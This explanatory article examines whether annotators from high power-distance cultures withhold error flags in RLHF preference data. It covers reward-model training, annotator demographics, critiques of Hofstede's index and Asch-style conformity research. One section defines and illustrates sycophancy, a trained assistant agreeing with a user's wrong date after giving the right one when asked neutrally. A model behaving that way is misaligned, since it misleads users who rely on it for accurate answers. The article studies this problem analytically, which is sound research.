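# Cultural Deference to Authority and Its Effect on Human Feedback Data

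## How does human feedback train a model, and where could deference enter?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude go through two broad stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any text, including falsehoods and insults. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant. Much of the guidance for this stage has come from annotators, people who are paid to judge a model's answers. The best-known way of using their judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The client is the company or researcher who commissions the judgments, writes the instructions and pays for the work.

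Annotators work in many countries, and societies differ in how freely a person may contradict a teacher, parent or boss. An annotator who grew up avoiding such contradiction might doubt a model's confident answer but not mark it as wrong, or might choose the more assertive of two answers because it sounds knowledgeable. Deference here means withholding or softening a contrary judgment because the source seems to have authority. If it is common among annotators, models have been learning from answers containing errors that annotators noticed but did not mark.

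### Forms of feedback

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's possible answers. Second, the client combines the rankings where several people judged the same answer. Third, the rankings are used to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Fourth, the assistant is trained against the reward model's scores. Deference would enter at the first step, when annotators judge the answers.

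*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor to ChatGPT. Annotators gave nearly every kind of feedback in use. They wrote example answers to some prompts. For other prompts, they read four to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered yes/no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up, or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers from best to worst. A "yes" to the question about making things up is an error flag, a mark that the answer contains a mistake.

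The remaining form of feedback is the written correction. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) audited the public documentation of six model families and found that two used corrections. Anthropic let annotators edit one of the model's answers. For Llama 3, Meta ranked the annotator's edited version above the chosen answer, and the chosen answer above the rejected one.

These tasks require different amounts of confidence from an annotator. Choosing between two answers doesn't require contradicting either one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Deference could still affect the choice through tone. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *Position* that comparisons tend to favor assertive or rhetorically striking answers. They describe a general tendency and don't break it down by country, so any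 cultural effect would have to be in addition to it. To flag an error, the annotator has to say that a fluent paragraph is wrong. An optional edit requires them to write something better as well, and if they skip it, the data won't show any doubt they had.

InstructGPT's rankings trained its reward model, but Chalkidis found no mention of the yes/no marks being used for training. Ouyang and colleagues used those marks for evaluation. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, they reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An annotator who let errors pass in this evaluation would have made both models look more truthful without changing either model.

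Some developers have discarded weak preferences or given them less weight when training a reward model. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties before training. Anthropic, according to Chalkidis, threw out comparisons in which the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference. For Llama 2, Meta kept four grades of preference and trained the reward model to score two answers further apart when the annotator had called one "significantly better". Under any of these rules, an annotator who habitually answers "about the same" or "slightly better" has less influence on the reward model than one who states strong preferences. Deference could therefore produce wrong labels and also reduce the influence of labels from people who defer.

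### From choices to a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and annotators can't read every answer a model will ever give. The reward model fills the gap. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, the reward *r*, for any prompt and answer. To fit those numbers to human choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

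P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of zero, it predicts 50 times in 100, and with a gap of 2.2, about 90. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

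Training reverses this calculation, because the developer has the choices and needs the rewards. For each recorded choice, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a choice of A and 1.31 for a choice of B. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the total penalty over all choices as small as possible. If annotators pick A 73 times in 100, the gap between the rewards for A and B settles near 1.

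This formula has no term for why the annotator chose A, so an answer chosen for being correct gains reward in the same way as one chosen for sounding confident. Because the reward model generalizes to answers no annotator saw, it can also reward those answers for whatever feature the chosen ones shared.

One annotator's habits also enter the data many times. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a team of about 40 ranked the answers to InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model merely copied the quirks of particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the choices of annotators it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop is decent evidence that the model wasn't just copying individual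 quirks, but it is no evidence against a tendency that all five groups shared, because the left-out group would have the same tendency and the accuracy would hold up.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. No human takes part in this loop. Many later developers use a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Human choices play the same role in both methods, so the question about deference applies to both.

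### Who the annotators are

OpenAI hired roughly 40 annotators for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Among those respondents, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, with 5% for each of seven other nationalities. In a group that small, 22% is about four people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) overstates these figures, putting Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers, when they were 44% of the survey's respondents.

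Other early projects used quite different groups of annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes OpenAI's previous work on summaries, reports that of the 21 annotators who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Anthropic's first annotators all lived in the United States.

Two details of the InstructGPT project make its labels harder to interpret. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a loose cutoff at 75%. This could favor people who are good at guessing what the client wants or people who catch the same errors as the researchers, and the agreement score can't distinguish between them. OpenAI also instructed annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when labeling the training data, so someone who ranked a useful answer with a small factual error first may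 simply have been following instructions.

Chalkidis found that almost all public information about annotators' hiring, training and backgrounds comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documentation gives no further details about its annotators from GPT-4 onward, and the documentation for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen gives none at all. Anthropic mentions "several data work platforms" that manage its workers. Journalists have reported large-scale outsourcing to poorer countries, but the companies' technical documents don't mention it. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

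Academic papers document their annotators only somewhat better. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Authors stated how they had recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but gave the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. In the 41 papers that the team coded by hand, so few gave annotators' nation of origin that the agreement statistic for that item was unstable. One exception is *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, which describes a qualification test for outside annotators and a compulsory calibration phase before they started work.

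Even public preference datasets often lack the information needed to study deference. Xu and colleagues point out that the major ones either have one annotator per example or merge several annotators' labels into one. They cite an analysis of two datasets that kept the individual labels, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Once a client has merged the labels, nobody can check whether the dissenters came from one country and the majority from another.

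The pool of labelers has also widened. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, lists among those who now label training data crowdworkers, domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, researchers and their students, and language models. Ordinary users also contribute when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture the method reflects, reports that OpenAI's users could give feedback from 193 countries. These users have no client to please, so their social situation is rather different from that of paid annotators.

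### How much of the feedback is still human

People supply a much smaller share of the feedback used to train models than they did in 2022, though nobody outside the companies knows the proportion. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that AI feedback, in which a language model does the annotator's job, has become the default. Much of the shift is due to price, since a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and one from a model costs less than a cent. Model-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers used at the start of post-training, but the change is less clear-cut for preference data. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset, and that in some recent research the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

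In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need annotators' opinions. They can reward the model when a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known one, so an annotator's reluctance can't affect the reward. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judgment is still needed for things that no outside check can settle, like the quality of an explanation.

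AI labeling probably doesn't make the question about annotators obsolete, for two reasons. First, although the preferences in AI-labeled data come from the labeling model rather than a sample of people, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that model has often been trained on human feedback itself and may pass on what it learned. Second, many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. If people increasingly get the hard cases, they are also judging the answers they are least sure about, where they have the most room to defer.

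Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Cultural deference, if it exists to any significant extent, would be an exception because it would bias the human data.

### Deference is not sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model agreeing with or flattering its user when it should correct them. It is easy to confuse with an annotator's deference because both involve a failure to contradict, but a sycophantic model gives way to its user, while a deferential annotator gives way to an authority.

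An annotator reads an answer that dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1658, ten years too late. They suspect the mistake but don't flag it because they assume the model must be right. This is deference, and it happens during data collection. Months later, the finished assistant shows sycophancy when it agrees with a user who says the treaty dates from 1658, even though it gives 1648 when asked neutrally.

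Deference among annotators is not enough on its own to show that a model will become sycophantic. Annotators who defer to confident answers reward confidence, and an assistant that has learned to sound confident may well stand its ground against a mistaken user, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Sycophancy can also arise without deferential annotators. At Anthropic and for Llama 2, annotators judged replies to prompts they had written themselves, and a person can enjoy having their own opinion confirmed without deferring to the model. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers as an open research question, which he credits to John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

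Whether deference is a fault depends on what the client wants the labels for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the client's judgment to cases the client has no time for, supply independent evidence about some fact, or decide, as representatives of the public, how a model should behave. An annotator in the first role should set aside personal views and answer as the client would. If an annotator in the second role suppresses a doubt about whether an answer is true, the client loses information. Finding factual errors falls mostly under this second role, but clients seldom tell annotators which role they have.

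### Four links from culture to model

For an annotator's upbringing to affect a trained model, four things have to hold.

1. **Culture shapes a person's readiness to contradict.** The usual measure is power distance, meaning how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal. A national average says little about any single annotator, so this link needs evidence about individuals as well as countries.
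2. **The task triggers that readiness.** Someone who would never correct a boss may correct a chatbot with pleasure. The annotator has to perceive authority somewhere, whether in the model's assured prose or in the client who will check the work.
3. **The label changes.** The annotator flags fewer errors, or prefers more assertive answers, than an equally knowledgeable person who doesn't defer. An annotator who never spotted the error, who struggled with the English, or who rates everybody kindly will leave very similar data behind.
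4. **The trained model changes.** The altered labels have to survive the client's filters and the mixing with other people's labels and with AI feedback, and then be consistent enough for the reward model to pick up.

Evidence for one link in the chain from culture to labels is not evidence for the next, and the effect shrinks with each link. Suppose culture correlated at 0.3 with readiness to contradict, that readiness at 0.3 with behavior in the task, and that behavior at 0.3 with the labels. If nothing else connected them, culture and labels would correlate at 0.027, which a study of a few hundred annotators would almost certainly miss. Even so small an effect could matter in training. Annotators' random mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grows, but a bias shared by the whole pool stays in the reward model however many labels the client buys.

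## What is power distance, and does it predict who contradicts a superior?

Power distance is the degree to which a society accepts unequal power. Researchers usually measure it with the Power Distance Index, a country score that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede published in 1980. One of the survey questions behind the index asks how often people are afraid to contradict their boss, so the index is an obvious first place to look for annotators who might withhold disagreement.

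It is much less clear that the index predicts what people do. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries in which people had to choose between trusting their own eyes and agreeing with a group that was plainly wrong. How often they gave in was not significantly related to power distance, but it was related to a separate score for individualism. The groups were mostly fellow students rather than superiors, so power distance could still affect whether people contradict a superior.

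### Where the scores come from

Hofstede got his data from IBM, which surveyed its employees in 1967–1969 and again in 1971–1973. By Bond and Smith's count, the two rounds produced 117,000 questionnaires from 88,000 people in 67 countries. IBM intended the surveys as a management tool, not to compare cultures. As Hofstede explains in *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006), he analyzed the answers years later, comparing employees in the same seven occupations across countries.

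According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the question most central to power distance was how often employees are afraid to express disagreement with their managers. Another question was which style of manager employees preferred: autocratic, paternalistic, consultative, or democratic. Hofstede averaged the answers by country and turned the averages into a score. The scale runs roughly from 0 to 100, according to *The 6D model of national culture* on his website.

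LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reprints Hofstede's 1997 table of power distance scores. Among countries where annotators work, the Philippines scores 94, Venezuela 81, India 77 and the United States 40. Kenya is covered only by a score of 64 for East Africa. Malaysia has the highest score, 104, and Denmark has 18. The 54-point gap between the Philippines and the United States reflects different average answers from IBM employees in the two countries. The scale has no natural zero, so the gap doesn't mean that Filipinos are more than twice as deferential as Americans.

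Missing scores like Kenya's are common. In *Hofstede's globe* (2021), Gert Jan Hofstede writes that large parts of the world lack studies thorough enough to give reliable data. He filled the gaps on his map with his best guesses and asks people not to use them in research. Anyone who downloads a complete set of country scores should check which ones come from surveys.

### The 2013 formula

Other researchers can compute the index for their own samples with the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that Hofstede revised several times. The latest version dates from 2013. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, give its questions and weights. Four questions go into power distance, each with answers from 1 to 5:

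- **Question 2:** how important it is to have a boss you can respect (1 = of utmost importance, 5 = of very little or no importance)
- **Question 7:** how important it is that your boss consults you on decisions involving your work (same scale)
- **Question 20:** how often, in your experience, subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher (1 = never, 5 = always)
- **Question 23:** whether organizations should at all cost avoid giving subordinates two bosses (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree)

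If m02 is a country's average answer to question 2, and so on, the weights give this formula:

Power Distance Index = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

C is the same for every country, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Suppose a country averages 1.8 on question 2, 2.4 on question 7, 3.2 on question 20 and 2.8 on question 23. The first part of the formula is 35 × 0.6 = 21 and the second is 25 × 0.4 = 10, for a total of 31 plus C. The score would rise by 25 points if fear of contradicting the boss rose by a full step, from 3.2 to 4.2, but by 35 points if people attached one step less importance to being consulted.

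A high power distance score doesn't have to come from fear of contradicting a superior, because only one question in four asks about that fear. Even that question asks about subordinates in general, so someone who regularly argues with their boss could truthfully answer "usually" if their colleagues keep quiet.

The *Values Survey Module* page on Hofstede's website also limits the questionnaire to comparing samples from two or more societies that match in everything except culture. Researchers may not use it to compare occupations or individuals. People can calculate a personal score, but the page warns that it mostly reflects their own personality, which they can't separate from the culture that raised them. A client who used the questionnaire to screen out high-scoring job applicants would therefore have no support from its designers.

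### GLOBE: how society is and how it should be

A second large survey, GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), was modeled on Hofstede's study. Between 1994 and 1997, some 170 volunteer researchers surveyed about 17,000 managers at 951 local organizations in food processing, financial services and telecommunications, across 62 societies. GLOBE measured nine cultural dimensions, including power distance. For each dimension, managers answered one set of questions about how their society is and another about how it should be.

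GLOBE found that in countries where managers described more hierarchy, they tended to want less of it. The correlation between the two power distance scores was −0.43. Six of the other eight dimensions also had negative correlations between their two scores.

GLOBE's editors concluded that the relationship between practices and values is more complex than they had assumed. Hofstede thought the problem was the questions, because most managers have no basis for comparing their own society with others and so complain about it when asked to describe it. A manager who wants less hierarchy reports that there is too much. He also objected to asking only managers about leadership, which he compared to judging a product's quality by asking its maker instead of its buyers. In IBM's early surveys, bosses and their subordinates had described the bosses' leadership very differently.

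Hofstede's explanation is plausible, but the same negative correlation would appear if the managers described their societies accurately and resented what they saw. Either way, the choice of score matters for annotation. If annotators behave like the people around them, the "as is" score should better predict who stays quiet. If they act on their own convictions when working alone, the "should be" score might be better, and it would often rank countries in the opposite order. A finding that "power distance" predicts labels is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which score they used.

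### Objections to the index

Brendan McSweeney published the best-known critique of Hofstede's work in the journal *Human Relations* in January 2002. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that most of it repeated the old objections that surveys can't measure culture, that one company's subsidiaries can't represent whole nations, and that the data were out of date.

The objection to the sample is reasonable, since IBM's employees were mostly well-educated, well-paid men in white-collar jobs, as Gerlach and Eriksson note. Hofstede answered that he never needed a representative sample, because he was measuring differences between countries. If engineers in Manila and New York work for the same company and still answer differently, neither job nor employer explains the difference. He also checked his results outside IBM by putting some of the same questions to 362 managers at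 a business school in Lausanne, who came from about 30 countries and worked for unrelated organizations. The main country differences appeared again, and since everyone answered in English, translation couldn't have caused them.

Matching people by job is a good way to compare averages between countries, but it doesn't match them by social position. An IBM engineer in Manila around 1970 probably stood much further from the average Filipino than an IBM engineer in New York did from the average American. The power distance index could therefore be too low or too high for the rest of the population, by a different amount in each country.

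Hofstede defended his scores mainly by pointing to their correlations with outside measures. His 1980 book listed about 90 significant correlations, and by 2001 he counted more than 400. The measures included income inequality and the share of their budgets that rich countries spend on development aid. The count is hard to judge without knowing how many correlations he and others tested, and these two measures are only distantly related to whether one person corrects another. Hofstede also conceded that replications usually confirm most but not all of his dimensions, and that the confirmed dimensions vary between replications.

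In the IBM data, power distance had a strong negative correlation with national wealth, and Hofstede controlled for wealth when he checked his scores against other measures. Comparisons of annotators also need to control for it. Annotators from high-scoring countries will tend to be from poorer countries, and they may avoid trouble with a client because they need the income.

#### Do the questions measure one thing?

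The most serious recent evidence against the index concerns its reliability. Gerlach and Eriksson asked 22,863 people in 57 countries, mostly students, the four power distance questions from the 2013 version of the scale. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Hofstede's original three-question scale had scored 0.84. The 2013 version scored −0.71, which can only happen if the answers tend to move in opposite directions from country to country. When Gerlach and Eriksson included only female students aged 18 to 28, to make the countries more comparable, alpha was still −0.34.

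The new country scores also correlated only weakly with the official ones, at 0.17 across 51 countries. For the question about fear of contradicting a boss or teacher alone, the correlation was 0.14. The official index therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation between countries in how much of this fear students reported.

An unusual sample probably doesn't explain the result, because the same participants' country averages on personal autonomy values correlated at 0.65 with nationally representative surveys. Gerlach and Eriksson attribute the result to the questionnaire, arguing that only the question about having two bosses resembles one from the original IBM survey. That is hard to reconcile with EBSCO's account, in which fear of disagreeing with managers was the central question from the start. If EBSCO is right, new wording alone can't explain the weak correlation for that question.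 Countries may have changed since 1970, or students thinking of teachers may differ from employees thinking of managers.

Other replications have gone better. *Medical Students' and Trainees' Country-By-Gender Profiles*, a comparison of 16 countries, found a significant correlation between its power distance scores and Hofstede's. Some countries still ranked very differently. Japan was second among the medical students and tenth in Hofstede's ranking, although Malaysia came first in both. Gerlach and Eriksson report that Anneli Kaasa and Michael Minkov, who wrote the manual for the 2013 questionnaire with Hofstede, failed to reproduce two of the model's other dimensions, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, across 47 countries.

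#### Are the scores too old?

Hofstede answered this objection by saying that the dimensions have centuries-old roots. The Values Survey Module page compares the scores to climate data, which change slowly, and says the scores rarely need updating. The best evidence on this is a 2012 meta-analysis by Vas Taras and colleagues, which Gerlach and Eriksson summarize. Replications matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, but the match weakened over the years. The true match may be weaker still, since studies that failed to reproduce the famous scores would have been harder to publish.

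Some annotation researchers have stopped using the index for this reason. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) chose the World Values Survey, which collects new data in regular waves, and pointed out that Hofstede's IBM measurements have had no comparable cross-national updates. For studying deference, the drawback is that neither of the two dimensions they took from the survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression, is specifically about contradicting a superior.

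### From a country's average to a person

Even a perfectly accurate country score would describe an average, and people within a country differ. According to Hofstede's website, there can be quite a bit of variation inside countries. A 2012 article he co-wrote, with Minkov as first author, gives a partial reply in its title, which states that cultural values "delineate homogeneous national clusters of in-country regions". If regions of one country resemble each other more than they resemble regions elsewhere, country is a meaningful grouping. But this concerns regional averages, and the people within each region can still range from meek to defiant, even when the averages are the same.

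How well a country's score predicts a person's attitude to authority depends on how much of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. The correlation between people's own attitudes and their country's true average is the square root of that share. If the share were a fifth, the correlation would be √0.2, or about 0.45. That assumes researchers know the true averages. If the official index correlated with those averages at only 0.17, as it did with Gerlach and Eriksson's scores, its correlation with an individual's attitude would be 0.17 × 0.45, or about 0.08. This is a pessimistic case, because the fault may lie in Gerlach and Eriksson's newer questionnaire rather than the index. But it shows how little a client might learn about an annotator's attitude to authority from the country on their profile.

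Inferring something about individuals from the averages of their groups is a mistake called the ecological fallacy. A relationship between group averages can disappear or even reverse among individuals. Suppose annotators in a high power distance country flag 40% of errors and those in a low power distance country flag 60%. Within each country, the annotators who most accept hierarchy might still flag more errors than their colleagues, because the client told them to flag errors and they take instructions seriously. Some other difference, such as experience with English, could explain the gap between the countries. In that case, a client who looked only at the averages and hired people with little respect for hierarchy would get fewer flags.

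To avoid this mistake, researchers have to measure attitudes and behavior in the same people. Boonghee Yoo, Naveen Donthu and Tomasz Lenartowicz published CVSCALE in 2011 to measure Hofstede's five dimensions in individuals. With each annotator's score, a researcher can test whether people who accept hierarchy more flag fewer errors than others in their country, and whether the difference between countries shrinks once the analysis accounts for individual scores. If both are true, the case for deference is much stronger than a correlation with the country index could make it. But individual scales add a problem, because people who tend to agree with any survey statement can appear to accept hierarchy.

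### What people do when a group is wrong

Behavior is a better test than attitudes, and the largest body of comparable experiments uses a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch from the early 1950s. A participant joins a group and says which of three lines is the same length as a fourth. People working alone make almost no mistakes. The other members of the group are actors, and on most trials they all give the same wrong answer, so the participant has to contradict them or repeat something visibly false.

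Bond and Smith's 133 experiments, with 4,627 participants, all used this task. When the majority was wrong, participants gave its answer 29% of the time on average, and between 0% and 60% of the time in individual experiments. Since people can see the right answer, psychologists regard most of this as compliance, meaning they agree aloud but disagree privately. An annotator who notices an error but doesn't flag it is doing something similar.

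Before this meta-analysis, comparisons of two or three countries had given inconsistent results, and some did not match the countries' power distance scores. In 1961 Stanley Milgram found more conformity among Norwegian students than French ones, although France scores 68 on Hofstede's power distance index and Norway 31. Experiments in Ghana, Zimbabwe and Fiji found more conformity than Asch had. An experiment in Japan found less conformity than in the United States, perhaps because the participants were among strangers. In a later Japanese experiment, people conformed much more with friends.

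John Berry's work, which used a different conformity task, comes closest to studying the effect of a deferential upbringing. In 1967 Berry compared the Temne of Sierra Leone, who farmed and raised children strictly, with Inuit on Baffin Island, who hunted and fished and raised children leniently. The Temne conformed more. Later studies in Australia, New Guinea and North America gave weaker support for this pattern. Berry also found signs that cultural differences shrank among people who had European schooling, lived in cities and held paid jobs. Many annotators fit this description, so they may differ less from one another than their countries' reputations suggest.

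Bond and Smith compared many more countries and controlled for the size of the majority, the share of women, the date and other features of each experiment. Higher individualism on Hofstede's scale clearly predicted less conformity. The coefficient was −0.007 per point, so a country scoring 50 points lower would show about 0.35 standard deviations more conformity. That difference is substantial, since the average effect of group pressure across all the experiments was 0.92 standard deviations. Two other value surveys, by Shalom Schwartz and Fons Trompenaars, gave similar results.

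Hofstede's power distance score, by contrast, did not significantly predict conformity, and neither did Schwartz's measure of hierarchy. One related measure did. Conformity was higher in countries where people told Trompenaars that status should come from an existing hierarchy rather than from achievement. But countries that favor achievement also tend to be individualist (the correlation with Hofstede's individualism score was 0.62), so this may be the individualism finding again.

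The analysis found no effect of power distance, but this is weaker evidence against one than 133 experiments would normally provide. Ninety-seven of them took place in the United States, and many other countries had only one. None took place in the Philippines, India, Kenya or Venezuela. The analysis used India's scores only as a stand-in for a group of Indian Fijians, who showed the largest effect of all. With so few countries, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of power distance. The small number of countries should also lower confidence in the individualism result, because the analysis counted each experiment as a separate observation even though all experiments from one country shared a single score.

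A second reason for caution is that fellow students have no authority over each other. A few of the experiments varied rank. In one, some participants faced actors of higher or lower rank, and others faced actors of equal or higher rank. In another, the actors posed as patients, technicians or physicians, and the participants were patients or technicians. Bond and Smith merged the results across these conditions because the differences were negligible. This is small but direct evidence against the idea that people give in more when a superior gives the wrong answer. It doesn't settle whether rank matters more in some cultures than in others, and the task was judging the length of lines, which physicians know no more about than patients or technicians do.

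Bond and Smith also question the word "conformity", which suggests submission and so reflects a Western belief that people ought to say what they think. Where people value harmony more, agreeing in public while disagreeing in private can be a form of tact. An annotator who keeps quiet out of courtesy might therefore flag errors readily once they learn that the client would find it helpful.

### Would the effect survive in annotation?

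Annotators usually work alone, and other annotators don't see their answers. This could make contradiction easier, but Bond and Smith's evidence on privacy is mixed. Across all the experiments they analyzed, conformity did not differ significantly in the 14 where the majority never learned the participant's answer. Privacy did reduce conformity when they included only experiments that used Asch's 1956 set of lines and removed four outliers. In this narrower group, people also conformed less in separate booths than face to face. The narrower result may be more trustworthy because the experiments were more alike, but Bond and Smith refined that analysis after seeing a poor fit.

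Letting people answer privately may also reduce conformity least in collectivist cultures, where clients would most want it to. Bond and Smith suggest that people in these cultures have taken on the group's goals as their own, so their public and private answers should differ less, but there were too few data to test this. The private answers were also hidden only from the group, and the experimenter still saw them. Similarly, annotators are anonymous to one another, but the client or its contractor can often link each label to an account.

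Social distance seems to somewhat weaken the pressure to conform. In the American experiments, people conformed less when the majority belonged to a different group, such as students of another subject, but the effect was not significant across the full set of countries. If it holds more widely, an annotator might find it easier to contradict a foreign company's chatbot than a colleague.

American participants also resisted more when the majority's answer was further from the truth, so annotators should be less likely to defer to a model's glaring mistake than to a subtle one. Bond and Smith expected cultural differences to be larger for matters of opinion than for the lengths of lines, and much of what annotators judge is closer to opinion. Warning participants that he would identify the correct lines at the end had no significant effect on conformity in Asch's experiments. This is mildly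 discouraging for clients who hope annotators will speak up if they expect a check.

Bond and Smith did not examine what happens when someone in charge explicitly invites people to object. Asch's participants were asked for their own judgment, and many still gave the group's. An annotation task with a box for marking errors invites objection more directly, because disagreement is part of the job. Experiments in which people judge lines alongside fellow students can't show whether such an invitation works equally well across cultures.

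The experiments also lack a superior who controls someone's income. Surveys of people in strict hierarchies don't fill this gap by themselves. Hofstede's 2002 reply mentions a large replication among airline pilots, for example, but the replication asked pilots the IBM questions and did not record which first officers corrected their captains. To connect power distance with contradiction, researchers would need to show people from several countries the same error, vary whether it comes from a peer or a boss, and measure each person's attitude to authority as well as how often they object.

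## Would an annotator defer to the model, or to the client?

An annotator could see either the model or the client as the authority. One who defers to the model lets its errors pass, but one who wants to please a client looking for errors has good reason to mark them.

Evidence on deference to the model comes mostly from surveys and experiments with ordinary users, and the best evidence on deference to the client comes from short interviews in Bangalore. None of the participants were marking a model's errors, so applying these results to annotation takes some extrapolation.

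### Do people treat AI as an authority?

Many people in India seem to defer to AI. Before ChatGPT's release, researchers conducted 32 interviews and surveyed 459 people there, and 79.2% of survey respondents indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers called this pattern "AI authority", meaning that people gave AI a legitimate power to influence their actions without adequate evidence of what the systems could do. The attitudes that accompanied it were faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude.

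Self-blame would probably damage annotation the most. An annotator who thinks an answer looks wrong but concludes that they must have misunderstood it has no reason to flag it, whereas one who forgives an error can still mark it.

Attributing this to hierarchy because India has a high Power Distance Index would mean inferring power distance from nationality. Everyone in the research was in India, so there was no less hierarchical country to compare it with, and the researchers chose India as a place where people see AI as something to aspire to. Respondents in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) similarly described high trust in automation and strong hopes that AI would raise living standards, and they said people saw public-sector AI projects as a way to overcome old inefficiencies. AI also gained authority from seeming "neutral" and "human-free". If that is the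 main reason, people trust AI because it is unlike the humans in charge, which is nearly the opposite of obeying it as they would a boss.

A similar pattern appears across many more countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Three in five people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Nicole Gillespie attributes this mainly to AI's greater relative benefits and opportunities for people in emerging economies.

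That comparison sorts countries by economic development, so any link to power distance is again an inference from nationality. The inference is risky because hierarchical countries also tend to be poorer, so they would probably show more trust in AI even if hierarchy had no effect on trust.

Novelty is another possible explanation, since people who have rarely seen AI fail may trust it too much. The survey gives this only limited support, because people in emerging economies reported more knowledge of AI than those in advanced economies (64% against 46%) and more training in it (50% against 32%). But these figures are self-reported, and people with little experience can easily overrate what they know.

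Trusting AI is also different from failing to check it. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* gives the survey's worldwide figures: 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI, yet only 46% are willing to trust AI systems. Many people evidently skip the check for reasons other than trust, such as haste, and an annotator paid by the task also has a motive to hurry. These worldwide totals don't show whether unchecked use is more common where power distance is high.

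People can also trust AI and still be critical of it. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of AI for health in Africa, 74–78% of the general public surveyed said they were likely or extremely likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. But 89% acknowledged concerns about it, and 47% were at least moderately concerned. People like these might find many faults in a model's answer if asked to look for them.

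Even when trust in the model leads annotators to flag less often, they may not be deferring to it. An annotator who has found chatbots reliable, and so reads their answers quickly, will miss errors without forming any disagreement to hold back.

### Power distance and trust in automation

Research on automation comes closer to measuring power distance itself. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and Sycara compared participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The three countries differ significantly on power distance as measured by CVSCALE, the questionnaire for individuals. But the researchers compared whole national groups, and they had no validated measure of how far each person shared the broader cultural pattern their country represented. They warn that they can't exclude other differences between the college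 populations, including computer skills and experience with automated systems. So although they measured power distance, they couldn't show that it caused the differences in how people used automation.

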